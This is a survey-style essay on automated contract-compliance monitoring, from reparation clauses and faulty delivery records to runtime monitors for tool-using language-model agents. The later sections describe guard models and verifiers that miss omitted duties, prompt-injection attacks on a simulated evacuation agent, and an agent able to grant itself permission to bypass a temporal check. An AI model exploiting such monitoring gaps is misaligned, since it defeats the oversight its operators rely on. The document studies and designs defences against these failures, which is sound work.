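Many contracts charge interest until the debt is paid. A drafter might write this as a clause that adds another 5% for every 10 days of delay and then refers back to itself. Neither language allows this. Camilleri and Schneider forbid reparations that form a cycle. CSL lets a clause restart itself after somebody performs an action, as a monthly rent clause needs, but not after a missed deadline. The drafter therefore has to limit the number of extensions. This restriction keeps the monitor from expanding a clause forever. It also fits the rule that every breach needs a date, because with an endless chain of reparations, a buyer who never paid would never be in breach.

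Paying late with interest in the sale also combines repair and punishment, which Mellema and Dignum's logic marks separately. In their example, someone who drops litter in a square can repair the violation by picking it up, and a second norm imposes a fine only if the litter is still there after a set time. In the sale, paying the £500 late repairs the buyer's violation, and the extra £25 is the punishment. A monitor that tracks the two separately can report on day 50 that the buyer has paid the debt but not the interest.

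### Did the late buyer comply?

A buyer who pays £525 on day 50 has done something the contract provides for. The languages differ on whether this counts as compliance.

| Approach | Result for a buyer who pays £525 on day 50 |
|---|---|
| Hvitved | The contract conforms, and the verdict does not mention the missed deadline |
| Camilleri and Schneider | The duty to pay is satisfied through its reparation; a separate flag is available for violations |
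| Díaz and colleagues | The trace is "good" but not "clean" |
| Mellema and Dignum | The violation occurred, and the buyer has repaired it |

Díaz and colleagues call a completed trace good if no violation remains at the end, and clean if no violation ever occurred. In the auction, a trace in which the seller does not send the item but the service refunds the buyer is good but not clean. They call a contract consistent only if some trace is both good and clean, and the parties can meet each duty in at least one such trace. Drafters can use this test to catch a contract that the parties could complete only by paying a penalty.

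Hvitved defends the more lenient view with the gentle murderer, a puzzle from the logic of obligation: do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently. Most people would say that a gentle murderer has still broken the main rule. Hvitved replies that this judgment relies on an unstated agreement about which rule matters most, and that a contract should not contain one because the parties may have conflicting interests. He argues that a party who wants the main duty to take priority should attach a penalty to breaking it. In his version, a person who kills gently and goes to jail has not breached the contract.

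The blog post *Who's to Blame?* compares a breach in this sense to an unhandled exception, an error that a program has no instructions to handle. It calls the underlying attitude the "I can afford the ticket" theory, after a driver who regards a speeding fine as the price of driving fast. Under this theory, the drafter has to make the fine high enough.

The theory has a further consequence in CSL. The payment clause could also read:

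```
if Payment(a) where a = 500 due within 30D
then fulfilment
else <buyer> Payment(a) where a = 525 due within 10D
```

In this version the buyer's only duty is to pay £525 by day 55, and the contract offers a discount for paying £500 by day 45. If the extra 10 days run from the end of day 45, the two versions give the same verdict in every case, so the verdict alone cannot show whether the buyer paid late or declined a discount. *A timed contract calculus* allows comparisons that go beyond traces. In *Themulus*, Aranda García, Cambronero and colleagues describe a wider shift away from treating contracts simply as properties for the parties to satisfy.

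The lenient view is often enough to settle a single sale, since the supplier has the money and the interest. It causes trouble when another rule depends on the missed deadline. Suppose a separate credit agreement lets the supplier demand payment in advance after three late payments. A monitor that keeps only Hvitved's verdicts would never count a late payment. A monitor with a state for each obligation instance would have recorded the violation on day 45 and could apply the rule.

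## When the record and the facts disagree

A rule that counts late payments works only if the log shows when the buyer really paid. The monitors described so far mostly had a true and complete log, apart from records that arrived late. But if a driver forgets to scan a parcel, or a supplier enters a delivery that never took place, the monitor applies correct rules to an inaccurate log.

### One delivery, four faulty records

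Suppose the supplier in the sale delivers on day 8 but nobody records the delivery. The monitor reports the supplier in breach at the end of day 10. The missing record also affects the buyer's obligations. Without a delivery on record, the period for rejection never begins, the goods never count as accepted and no duty to pay arises. If the buyer keeps the goods and never pays, the monitor reports nothing on day 45.

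If the supplier never delivers but the log records a delivery, the monitor makes the opposite errors. It misses the supplier's breach, and on day 45 it reports a breach by a buyer who has received nothing. The buyer may not have known that it had seven days to object.

A monitor can also reach a wrong verdict from a true record. Suppose the driver unloads the goods at the buyer's former warehouse and scans them there. The unloading happened, but it does not count as delivery to the buyer. If the monitor treats every scan as a delivery, it reaches the same verdicts as it would if the delivery had been invented. The fault is in the monitor's rule, which should check the address, so a better scanner would not help. The rule can also be too strict. If the contract lets the driver leave goods with a neighbour but the monitor accepts only the buyer's signature, a supplier who delivers to the neighbour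 on time appears to be in breach. According to *Normative monitoring semantics and implementation* (2011), most frameworks of the time lacked a proper implementation of the step from brute events, such as unloading, to institutional facts, such as delivery.

Finally, the parties' logs can conflict. Suppose the supplier's log records the delivery on day 8 and the buyer's records it on day 11. By the buyer's log, the delivery was late, the power to reject lasts until day 18 and payment is due by day 48. A rejection on day 17 is valid by the buyer's log but too late by the supplier's. This can happen without either party lying, since the crates may have reached the gate on day 8 and waited three days for the warehouse staff to book them in. The dispute is then about which event counts as delivery.

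In the table, the buyer never pays in the first three cases and pays on day 47 in the last.

| Fault in the record | Verdict on the supplier | Verdict on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the delivery | False violation | Missed violation |
| The recorded delivery never happened | Missed violation | False violation |
| The recorded unloading does not count as delivery | Missed violation | False violation |
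| The logs differ, and day 8 is right | False violation by the buyer's log | Missed violation by the buyer's log |
| The logs differ, and day 11 is right | Missed violation by the supplier's log | False violation by the supplier's log |

The verdicts on the two parties err in opposite directions because the supplier's performance triggers the buyer's duty. If the record of a prohibited act is missing, the monitor misses a real breach instead of reporting a false one. A missing record that someone exercised a power can also lead the monitor to report a false breach. For example, if the buyer rejects the goods on day 12 and the message is lost, the monitor will report a missed payment on day 45.

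### Choosing who observes

In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, a journal article that extends a 2009 conference paper, Modgil, Oren and colleagues start from the ways a party could exploit such errors. In their example, a company's finance department must pay a supplier. If the duty counts as fulfilled only when the supplier reports receiving the money, the supplier can keep quiet and have the department punished, which they call sanction imposition. If a message from the department is enough, the department can send one without paying, which they call sanction avoidance.

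The framework therefore requires the parties to agree, before monitoring starts, on what counts as fulfilment, such as money in the supplier's account, and on who will observe it, such as the bank. Counting money in the account as fulfilment prevents sanction avoidance, but the supplier could still suppress the report if it were the observer.

A program then turns each norm into a small diagram, called a transition network, with five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Each arrow has a label naming the fact that opens it and the observer entitled to report that fact. For the duty to pay, it could work as follows:

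- When the agreed observer reports that the goods count as accepted, the monitor copies the network for this order and moves the copy to "activated".
- As long as day 45 has not ended, the copy moves to "not violated" and stays there.
- If the bank reports the payment, the copy moves from "not violated" to "expired", and the monitor reports fulfilment.
- If day 45 ends without such a report, the copy moves to "violated" and then to "expired".

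A buyer's message claiming payment triggers no arrow, because the label names the bank. Even the time comes from an observer, such as a calendar program. The labels also give a simple explanation of each verdict. In the original example, the buying department must accept the order and the finance department must pay, so a missing acceptance and a missing payment lead to "violated" by separate arrows.

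At the end of day 45, the conditions for moving to "violated" and to "expired" both become true. The monitor must check "violated" first, because otherwise an unpaid debt would go straight from "not violated" to "expired" and count as fulfilled. The published algorithm checks them in this order, but on the usual reading of its loops, it then moves on to "expired" before sending any report, so the violation goes unreported. The prototype evidently avoided this, since it reported an overdue repair as both violated and expired.

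In that prototype, an aircraft engine maker orders a repair at 13:00 and the service company has seven days, which the program simulates as seven minutes. In one run, the company sends a message at 13:04 that the engine is ready, and the monitor reports fulfilment. Modgil and colleagues point out that the message was an unwise choice of evidence, because the company could send it without repairing anything. The four runs show that the monitor processes messages as intended, but they do not test whether its verdicts match what happened to the engine.

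### When a reported violation is a real one

Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, apply the framework to the same industry. They claim that trusted observers give "some measure of assurance" that the monitor reports a violation if and only if one occurred. For the payment duty, each half of that "if and only if" needs its own conditions, assuming that the clock, the rules and the record of acceptance are correct:

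- To avoid false violations, every punctual payment must produce the agreed sign, and the bank must report every such sign.
- To avoid missed violations, the agreed sign must never appear without a punctual payment, and the bank must never report a sign that is not there.

The monitor cannot check these conditions itself. The prototype treats an unreported event as one that did not happen, so if an observer fails to report that a debtor met the deadline, the monitor records a breach. The open-world reasoners described earlier would leave such a case undecided. Trusting an observer therefore means relying on it to report every relevant event as well as to report truthfully.

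Modgil and colleagues suggest imposing norms on the observers and monitoring whether they comply. They argue that an eBay customer is more likely to trust reports from PayPal, which eBay owned, if PayPal faces sanctions for false ones. This discourages collusion, but somebody then has to observe the observer, and at some point the parties must accept a report that nobody checks.

### Duties that a monitor can only partly see

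A monitor may also be accurate but observe only part of what happens. Dastani and colleagues distinguish work on such monitors from work on monitors that make errors. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) studies the accurate but limited kind.

They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state of the world. Two histories look the same to it if every question has the same answer at every step. Given a history and a norm, the monitor returns:

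- "true" (violated) if every history that looks the same violates the norm;
- "false" if none of them does;
- "undefined" if some do and some do not.

In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can tell only whether a car exceeds 70. A car at 80 gets the verdict "true". The camera cannot distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70, so both get "undefined".

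One remedy is to weaken the norm until the monitor can always decide it. For an obligation with a deadline, this takes three changes. The monitor starts the duty only when it is certain that the trigger has occurred, accepts anything that might be performance, and waits for a sign that the deadline has definitely come. In symbols, the obligation with trigger c, required condition φ and deadline d changes as follows:

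(c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)

Here c⁻ and d⁻ are the weakest conditions the monitor can test that guarantee c and d respectively, and φ⁺ is the strongest condition it can test that φ guarantees. Anything that violates the new norm also violates the old one, so the monitor may miss breaches but never reports a false one. Alechina and colleagues prove that any other approximation that never reports a false breach misses at least as many real ones.

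In the road example, the approximation is a duty to drive at 60 or 70, which only the car at 80 breaks. (The paper prints the opposite formula here, apparently by mistake, and that formula would penalise the cars at 60.) In the sale example, suppose the monitor can detect whether a van stops at the buyer's warehouse but not what it unloads. If every delivery comes by van, the approximate duty is that a van must stop there by day 10. If none does, the supplier is certainly in breach. The monitor misses the breach if a van brings the wrong goods or comes from another firm.

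The guarantee also depends on the background facts that connect what the monitor sees to what the contract requires. If the goods can arrive by rail, the absence of a van on day 10 no longer proves that the delivery is late, and the monitor will report a violation even when the goods came by rail on time. The guarantee does not cover a switched-off camera either, because the theory assumes that every answer is true.

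*Selective norm monitoring* objects that some norms, such as contracts and laws, cannot be modified. A supplier cannot replace "deliver the goods" with "send a van". But the parties could leave the contract as it is and use the weaker duty only as a test for automatic penalties, with a person examining the remaining cases. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are actually in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply, but a supplier who knows about the test could decide to send an empty van.

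The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments, so it does not show how many breaches a realistic monitor would miss. Constructing the approximation can take time exponential in the size of the norms. A much faster general method is unlikely, because Alechina and colleagues show that the problem is hard.

### Working out what nobody saw

A monitor can sometimes infer an event from its effects. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives the example of black-market sales, which the authorities cannot observe directly but can infer from the money laundering that follows. The same method could fill in the missing delivery record in the sale. If the buyer's stock list for day 9 includes the goods, the supplier must have delivered by then. A resale on day 12 proves less, because the goods could have arrived on day 11.

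Criado and Such work this out for three robots that move between six offices. No robot may enter an office that another one occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the first step the monitor sees robot 1 move from office *a* to office *b*, and sees nothing of the other two. It then reasons as follows:

- At the next step, a camera shows robot 3 leaving office *a*. Robot 3 started in *e*, so it must have moved from *e* to *a* while robot 1 still occupied *a*. The monitor has identified a violation.
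- Robot 2 started in *d*, from which it could reach only *a* or *e*. Both were occupied, so it broke the rule whichever way it went. The monitor has discovered a violation without knowing which move caused it.

If the monitor has to record a specific move for robot 2, it can follow a principle such as the presumption of innocence and choose the least serious possibility. In the example, it records the move to *e*, although robot 2 went to *a*. The monitor still reaches the right verdict, but the false record could cause trouble if another rule, such as one on liability for a collision, depends on where the robot went.

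Criado and Such propose an exhaustive search over all combinations of unseen actions and a faster method that considers each unseen robot separately. The exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, while the faster method's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of robots. In the example, the faster method also finds more, because only it tests for agents with no lawful move. In their evaluation, reconstruction significantly increased the number of violations and fulfilments the monitor detected.

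The method is more cautious about duties to act. It classes an obligation as fulfilled if the required action is known to have occurred, as violated only if every agent's action is known and none is the required one, and otherwise as "unknown". This prevents a gap in the log from becoming a false violation, but it requires more information than necessary. If the duty is the supplier's own, what the buyer did is irrelevant. And if the supplier's only van was in one of two distant cities at the deadline, the supplier was not delivering at that moment, whichever city the van was in. The published algorithm misses this case because it checks whether an agent's possible actions are all forbidden or all required, but not whether none of them is the required action.

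The model also has no deadlines, since an agent must perform an obligation in the same step in which it applies. To prove that the supplier missed the day 10 deadline, a version with deadlines would have to rule out a delivery at every step since the order. Inference is easy in the robot example because the robots must move at every step and have few places to go. A company can do many things on any day, so the monitor would probably have to return "unknown" much more often.

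### Several monitors, and who pays for them

In decentralised monitoring, several monitors each observe part of the system and share their observations. On day 46 of the sale, the bank knows that the buyer has not paid but not whether a payment was due. The carrier knows that the goods arrived but not whether the buyer rejected them. Together with whoever handles the buyer's messages, they can establish the breach. In Alechina and colleagues' terms, pooling the questions that several monitors can answer distinguishes histories that none of them could tell apart alone. Modgil and colleagues cite work by Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout that combines monitors in this way to check norms that no single monitor could check.

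Pooling works only if each monitor makes the effort to observe and shares what it finds. Criado and Such note that observation is so expensive that traffic authorities install speed radars in only a few critical places. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, treats the choice of monitors as a budget problem in which each possible monitor has a price and can determine only part of what is happening. Criado's *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a monitor that chooses which resources to use. In simulations and benchmark tests, this monitor detected more violations and fulfilments than other methods that run in reasonable time, and slightly fewer than optimal methods that do not.

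These methods assume that someone is willing to pay. That is usually true in a sale between two parties, because the supplier wants its money and the buyer wants its goods. It is less likely when a breach does a little harm to each of many people. Suppose a supplier underfills every box, costing each of 100 buyers £5, and that an inspection to prove it costs £50. The buyers lose £500 between them, but no buyer gains by paying for the inspection alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it.

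The buyers could share the cost of a professional monitor, but a monitor paid for each violation has a reason to report false ones, and one paid a fixed fee can save money by not looking.

### Who should hold the record

In the sale, a buyer who controls the delivery record can leave out the delivery, which puts the supplier in breach and means that no payment falls due. A supplier who controls it can record a delivery that never happened and claim the price. The supplier also gains if a real payment is left out of the payment record, and the buyer gains if a false one is added. Neither party should therefore have sole control of a record that determines either party's duties.

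**A third party**, such as a bank or a carrier, has less to gain from either error, and Modgil and colleagues' framework relies on such observers. According to their survey of related work, most approaches favour a single trusted intermediary. But a third party adds cost and may not be independent, since the supplier often chooses and pays the carrier. It also usually knows only part of what matters. A carrier can confirm that it unloaded six crates at the right address, but not that they contained the right goods.

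**Both parties.** Singh and Chopra expected the buyer's and the seller's databases to agree. If each party keeps its own log, a monitor can compare the two and use any difference as evidence. An entry against a party's own interest is fairly credible, so the monitor could apply these rules at the end of day 10:

| Delivery in the supplier's log | Delivery in the buyer's log | Verdict on the duty to deliver |
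|---|---|---|
| By day 10 | By day 10 | Fulfilled |
| None | By day 10 | Fulfilled, on the buyer's admission |
| None | None | Violated |
| By day 10 | None | Disputed |

This protects each party from events the other made up, but either can block a verdict by refusing to confirm an event. A contract needs a rule for the last row, for instance that a carrier's scan at the right address counts as proof of delivery unless the buyer disproves it.

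More observers can also help. Modgil and colleagues describe work by Daskalopulu and others in which several fallible observers each report which state they believe the contract is in. A program combines the reports, allowing for their uncertainty, and picks the most likely state. This would add little if the buyer and the supplier were the only observers, but adding a gate camera and a stock system could justify sending the buyer a reminder. It perhaps wouldn't justify ending the contract automatically, since the most likely state can still be the wrong one.

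A blockchain ledger such as the one Christie and colleagues used keeps the parties' copies consistent and stops anyone from backdating a delivery after a dispute begins, but it does not ensure that entries are true when they are made. If the supplier alone can enter deliveries, it can record one on day 8 that never happened, and the entry will stay on the ledger. If the buyer must countersign, the buyer can refuse to confirm a real delivery.

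A ledger works best for acts that take place on it. The contract could provide that a rejection counts only if the buyer enters it on the ledger by day 15. Making the entry is then the act of rejecting, so no rejection can go unrecorded. The same is true of a payment in a currency held on that ledger. An ordinary message service run by a third party can achieve much of this. Modgil and colleagues describe a contract system, by Molina-Jimenez and others, in which the parties must communicate through central components that check each message. However, crates are delivered physically, so any entry about them depends on someone who was at the warehouse.

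So it seems best to choose the record's holder separately for each kind of fact: the bank for payments, a shared channel for rejections, and, for deliveries, a carrier's scan that the buyer can contest within a fixed time. Who can make the entries matters more than whether they are stored on a blockchain or in an ordinary database.

For the disputes that remain, the monitor has to accept an outside decision. Suppose an arbitrator rules on day 70 that the supplier delivered on day 8. As with a late record under revisable verdicts, the monitor must recompute the contract state, which puts the payment deadline at day 45. The buyer has then been in breach for 25 days, even if it disputed the delivery in good faith. The contract could instead start the 30 days for payment from the ruling, but then any buyer could delay payment by disputing a delivery, unless the loser also owed interest from day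 45.

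## Tracking the duties of AI agents from contract state

Suppose the buyer in the sale is a company that leaves its purchasing to an AI agent, a large language model connected to software tools. To pay an invoice, the model writes a tool call, such as a request to transfer £500. A program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The company owes the money by day 45 whether a clerk or a model sends it. But most software for supervising AI agents examines their tool calls, and an agent that never pays makes no payment call to examine.

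### What monitors of AI agents check

The monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) read the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their results. Some of their rules contain time limits, but these only set how recent an earlier event must be to permit the present call. For example, a rule could require a manager's approval within the day before any transfer, and it would be checked only when the agent attempts a transfer.

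Other developers use guard models, language models that judge whether an agent is behaving safely. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that guard models mostly look for forbidden actions. Their study analysed runs in which coding agents had produced working software. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of the runs left a required safety step undone and 30.00% contained a forbidden action, according to labels assigned by another language model. In one case, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a backup program but did not add a check to reject expired logins.

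They then tested whether models could find such omissions in 120 runs that contained 339 of them. The three existing guard models found at most 5.60%. The best of the 14 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97%, and a guard model that the team trained for the purpose found 57.52%. These duties have no deadlines, and nobody wrote them down in advance, so the model has to infer them from the task and the log.

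### Agent-C and the payment that never comes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which stops a badly ordered call before it runs. A developer writes rules about the order of calls, for example that the agent must identify a customer before opening that customer's order. Agent-C keeps a numbered list of the calls so far, with their inputs and outputs. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C works as follows:

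1. It adds the proposed call to the list and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula.
2. A solver, which is a program that finds out whether a formula can be true, looks for any continuation of the list that satisfies every rule.
3. If there is one, the call runs. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a second language model simulates the customer.

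| Model | Tasks | Followed the policy, without → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
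| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100% figures follow largely from the design, since Agent-C runs only calls that fit the rules. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have reduced the number completed. Kamath and colleagues also wrote tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the customer succeeded in 29.4% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

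Agent-C can also express a duty to act. In simplified notation, the rule After(order, pay) requires a payment call at some point after each order. But Agent-C only numbers the steps and has no clock, so the rule cannot include "by day 45". The effect depends on how long the agent's session lasts:

- If the session stays open, the solver can always assume a later payment. Agent-C therefore raises no objection on day 46, or on day 400.
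- If the model stops calling tools and gives its final answer, Agent-C checks the whole list and ends the session in an error state if the payment is missing. An agent that places the order and then finishes would trigger this on day 0, when the company has weeks left to pay.

Adding dates to the calls would not fix this. A rule could require the payment call to be dated no later than day 45, but on day 60 the solver could still assume a future call dated "day 40". Rules about later calls also cannot refer to the results of those calls, so a transfer that the bank declines would satisfy the duty to pay.

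The solver's search for a continuation does give a duty some protection. Suppose a second rule forbids payments after the agent closes the company's bank account. By the paper's definitions, Agent-C would block the agent from closing the account while a payment was outstanding, because no continuation could satisfy both rules once the account was closed.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that has the agent make a plan, then checks before execution that every successful route through the plan includes the required follow-up steps. For example, one rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. NeMo, a rival system, can block a write that lacks an earlier read, but cannot ensure that the later read happens. *Soteria*'s system also checks for outstanding obligations when the task is complete, which in the sale example may be well before or after day 45.

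### When a deadline becomes a ban on lateness

A system with a clock can have the same gap. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, supervise simulated agents that do military staff work, such as arranging the evacuation of casualties by air. For each tool call, their monitor checks where people, goods and data may go, what must have happened earlier and how recently, and what the free text in a message or cargo list describes. It first applies the call to a copy of the simulated world, and carries it out only if the checks pass.

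All nine attacks designed for the evacuation agent succeeded without the monitor, and none succeeded with all three checks at their strictest setting. With any one check alone, 78% still succeeded. In a larger simulation of 400 missions, a simple planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77.0% of missions without the monitor and in none with it. With the monitor, the planner delivered the casualty's record in 85% of missions, down from 100%, and abandoned the other 60 missions because it could reach no permitted destination.

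Most of these tests used scripted agents. In a small test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, planted instructions led the agent to a prohibited result in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in 0 of 12 with it.

The standing orders in the evacuation scenario require the agent to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour. The monitor applies this as a condition on launching an aircraft:

launch for an urgent casualty → a report of the casualty within the past hour

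A launch at minute 50 passes the test, but one at minute 61 fails. If the agent never requests a launch, the monitor has no call to check and reports nothing. Kekatos and colleagues confirm that none of their clauses is an obligation about the future, and say the system cannot yet express a duty such as getting the casualty to a surgical facility. Adding such duties would require verdicts that later events can change, which their present design avoids.

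The rule also changes the duty from "evacuate within the hour" to "do not launch after the hour", so the monitor blocks the flight at minute 61, although the casualty presumably still needs it. In Governatori and colleagues' typology, this duty should survive its deadline, as the duty to pay an invoice does, but the monitor treats it as if it had lapsed.

So Agent-C can detect a missing required call when a session ends, and the multi-aspect monitor can detect a late call, but neither can report at the end of day 45 that the company has not paid.

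### Leaving the deadline to the agent

The company could simply tell the agent to pay on time. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, tested whether small models could do an easy part of that job, judging whether a stated deadline has passed. The models had 2.8 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and each answered yes-or-no questions about eight scenarios. In one, a team must deploy to a chemical spill within 20 minutes of an alert, and the alert came 25 minutes ago.

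With conversational wording, three models made no errors, one was wrong 54.5% of the time, and two were wrong every time. When Marín reworded the questions in a more structured form, the three perfect models did much worse:

| Model | Errors, conversational wording | Errors, structured wording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0% | 62.5% |

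Further training on 200 artificial examples improved four models by 12.5 to 37.5 percentage points and made Phi-3-mini worse.

The figures need some caution. With eight scenarios, Qwen2.5's drop to 62.5% accuracy means three wrong answers. Marín tested eight models, but the table of first results lists only six. The paper also reports that the two worst models answered "yes" to everything, which should have given them 50% accuracy, because "yes" was the right answer in four of the eight scenarios. Marín's conclusion that models cannot reliably learn to respect deadlines by predicting text seems far too strong for this evidence. The study does show that a small model's correct answer to one wording does not reliably predict its answer to another.

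An agent that buys goods has a harder task than Marín's models, because nobody asks it on day 45 whether the deadline has passed. It has to remember the duty, notice the date and act. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests something closer to this. Agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step they choose an everyday activity and decide whether any of 81 postponed tasks is due, such as taking medicine at 21:00. The F1 score falls when an agent misses a task that is due or does one that is not due.

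GPT-5.4's best result was 79.1%, in a set-up where the agent could switch on periodic reminders for itself. The eight models averaged 65.1% in that set-up. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's own score, but its tables show that it is the average.) Agents did worse on tasks that they learned about on one day and had to carry out on a later day, and on tasks that someone had cancelled or rescheduled. Averaged over the models, no set-up achieved more than 50% on either kind. Both kinds matter in the sale, where a month passes between acceptance and the payment deadline and the supplier may agree to extra time.

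Models stronger than GPT-5.4 may do better, but in Feng and colleagues' test, the later GPT-5.6 Sol found only 47.79% of the steps that agents had left undone. Five recent models found an average of 42.82% of such steps when at most four actions had followed the start of the earliest duty, and 25.48% when more than 16 had. Finding missed steps differs from carrying out one's own tasks, but these results also suggest that duties become easier to miss as other work accumulates.

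Part of the difficulty is that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) evaluated 18 models and found that they often failed to allow for the time between messages when deciding whether to call a tool. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. With a real-time limit, they often did much better if the program told them how much time remained.

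Letting an agent keep its own to-do list helped little in Liu and Gabriel's tests. The average score rose only from 60.0% to 62.8%, and the success rate on tasks for a later day fell from 44.6% to 37.5%. There were only seven such tasks, and the fall amounts to four fewer successes in 56 attempts. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) reports more success with a store outside the model, where each postponed commitment is a record with fixed fields. In its tests, small models using this store achieved higher F1 scores than larger models with other memory aids.

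These results are a good reason to keep both the list of duties and the clock outside the agent, though none of the studies tested whether an agent would often forget an ordinary invoice.

### A contract monitor for an AI buyer

In the design proposed below, the monitor tracks the contract between the company and the supplier and never reads the agent's tool calls. Much of the design comes from systems described in earlier sections.

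A contract register stores the agreed terms as rules like those for the sale. People at both firms approve the rules once, before the agent buys anything. When the agent places an order on day 0 and the supplier confirms it, the register creates the duty to deliver by day 10. The supplier cannot register an order alone, because it could then invent an order that the agent never placed.

The agent must not be able to mark its own duties as fulfilled or postpone their deadlines. Kekatos and colleagues found that this is easy for a designer to overlook. Their agent had access to the tool that grants permission to release a medical record, so it could grant itself permission and then release the record without failing the temporal check. They fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring those issued by the agent. In the sale, the only entry the agent can make alone after the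 order is a rejection of the goods, which the company has authorized it to make.

The monitor gets its information from the trusted observers described in the previous section. The carrier reports deliveries, the bank reports payments, and the register reports rejections and any changes that both firms have agreed to.

A program outside the agent sets the timers. Each notice to the agent includes the date, the amount and the number of days left, so the model does not have to work them out.

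If the agent never pays, the monitor produces the following reports.

| Day | What reaches the monitor | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order and the supplier's confirmation | The supplier must deliver by day 10 |
| 8 | The carrier's record of delivery | The company can reject the goods until the end of day 15 |
| 15 | A timer event, with no rejection on record | The goods count as accepted, and the company must pay £500 by day 45 |
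| 38 | A warning timer | To the agent: no payment on record, seven days left |
| 42 | A warning timer | To a named employee: no payment on record, three days left |
| 45 | A timer event, with no payment on record | The deadline has passed, and the company appears to be in breach |
| 48 | The end of the waiting period for late bank records | The duty to pay was violated at the end of day 45 |

The report on day 15 matters most for an AI buyer, because the duty to pay begins without any message or tool result for the agent to react to. If the agent's session ended after the order, it may not be running at all that day. The monitor still creates the duty and can start a new session to handle it.

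On day 45, the monitor uses the bank's records, rather than the agent's log, to check for payment. If the agent requests the transfer on day 44 and the payment tool returns "request received", but the bank then declines the transfer for lack of funds, the monitor will find no payment.

The monitor's verdict names the company as answerable, because the company is the party to the contract and the agent is software acting on its behalf. The register should therefore record which company each agent acts for and the limits of the agent's authority, such as a maximum price per order. If an agent with a £1,000 limit orders goods for £5,000, the register can reject the order before any duty arises. If the agent emails such an order to the supplier, whether the company is bound is a question of law that the monitor cannot settle.

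Kekatos and colleagues write that an operator who accepts an agent's recommendation inherits responsibility for it. This fits a staff officer who reads and approves a proposal. But an AI buyer may place hundreds of orders that nobody reads, so the company has to name someone in advance who receives the warnings and can make the payment. The employee who gets the notice on day 42 has this role.

The parts of the design have been through very different amounts of testing.

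| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Rules and timers that track duties | Demonstrated in Farrell and colleagues' program for service contracts |
| Finding missed deadlines in stored records | Demonstrated on a small scale with Custard |
| Verdicts based on agreed observers | Demonstrated in four simulated runs by Modgil and colleagues |
| Blocking badly ordered tool calls | Demonstrated on benchmark tasks by Kamath and colleagues |
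| Warning an AI agent about a contract deadline, then an employee | Proposed |
| The whole arrangement with an AI agent as the buyer | Proposed |

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts would not suit this buyer because they halt an agent that runs out of time, but the company needs its agent to pay even after the deadline.

### What the monitor gains by ignoring the agent

The monitor can report the missing payment without access to the model's reasoning, instructions or tool log. This matters most to the supplier, because the company would probably not let a trading partner read its agent's logs. Both firms can run the same monitor on the same records. The monitor also keeps working if the company replaces the model on day 20, hands the task to another agent or has an employee make the payment.

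A monitor that checks tool calls can miss violations made through tools it does not cover. When Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around their checks, they found three tools that could place a casualty's record somewhere forbidden without going through the spatial check. They had found each gap by a different accident, so they wrote a test that covers every tool able to place a record. The contract monitor avoids this problem for payments, because a transfer appears in the bank's records whichever tool the agent used.

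The drawback is that the monitor depends on outside records, and some duties leave none. Suppose the contract requires the company to delete the supplier's technical drawings within 30 days of delivery. No bank or carrier can confirm the deletion. A program inside the company could check whether the files still exist without access to the agent's reasoning or tool log. But the supplier would have to trust that program, and it would not find a copy that the agent had sent elsewhere.

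### Objections to the design

The monitor reports the breach at the end of day 45, when it is too late to pay on time. The warnings on days 38 and 42 solve much of this problem, and the monitor can easily produce them because the deadline has been in its records since day 15. A drafter should set the last warning early enough for someone to act on it. If bank transfers take three days, a warning on day 44 is too late.

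Reminders can also cause mistakes. When Liu and Gabriel's program prompted agents every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for new information, the eight models together carried out 489 actions that were not due, compared with 199 without the prompts. A notice that names one order, one sum and one date leaves less to misjudge than these general prompts, but the benchmark did not test such notices. The company should also make sure that a second reminder cannot trigger a second payment.

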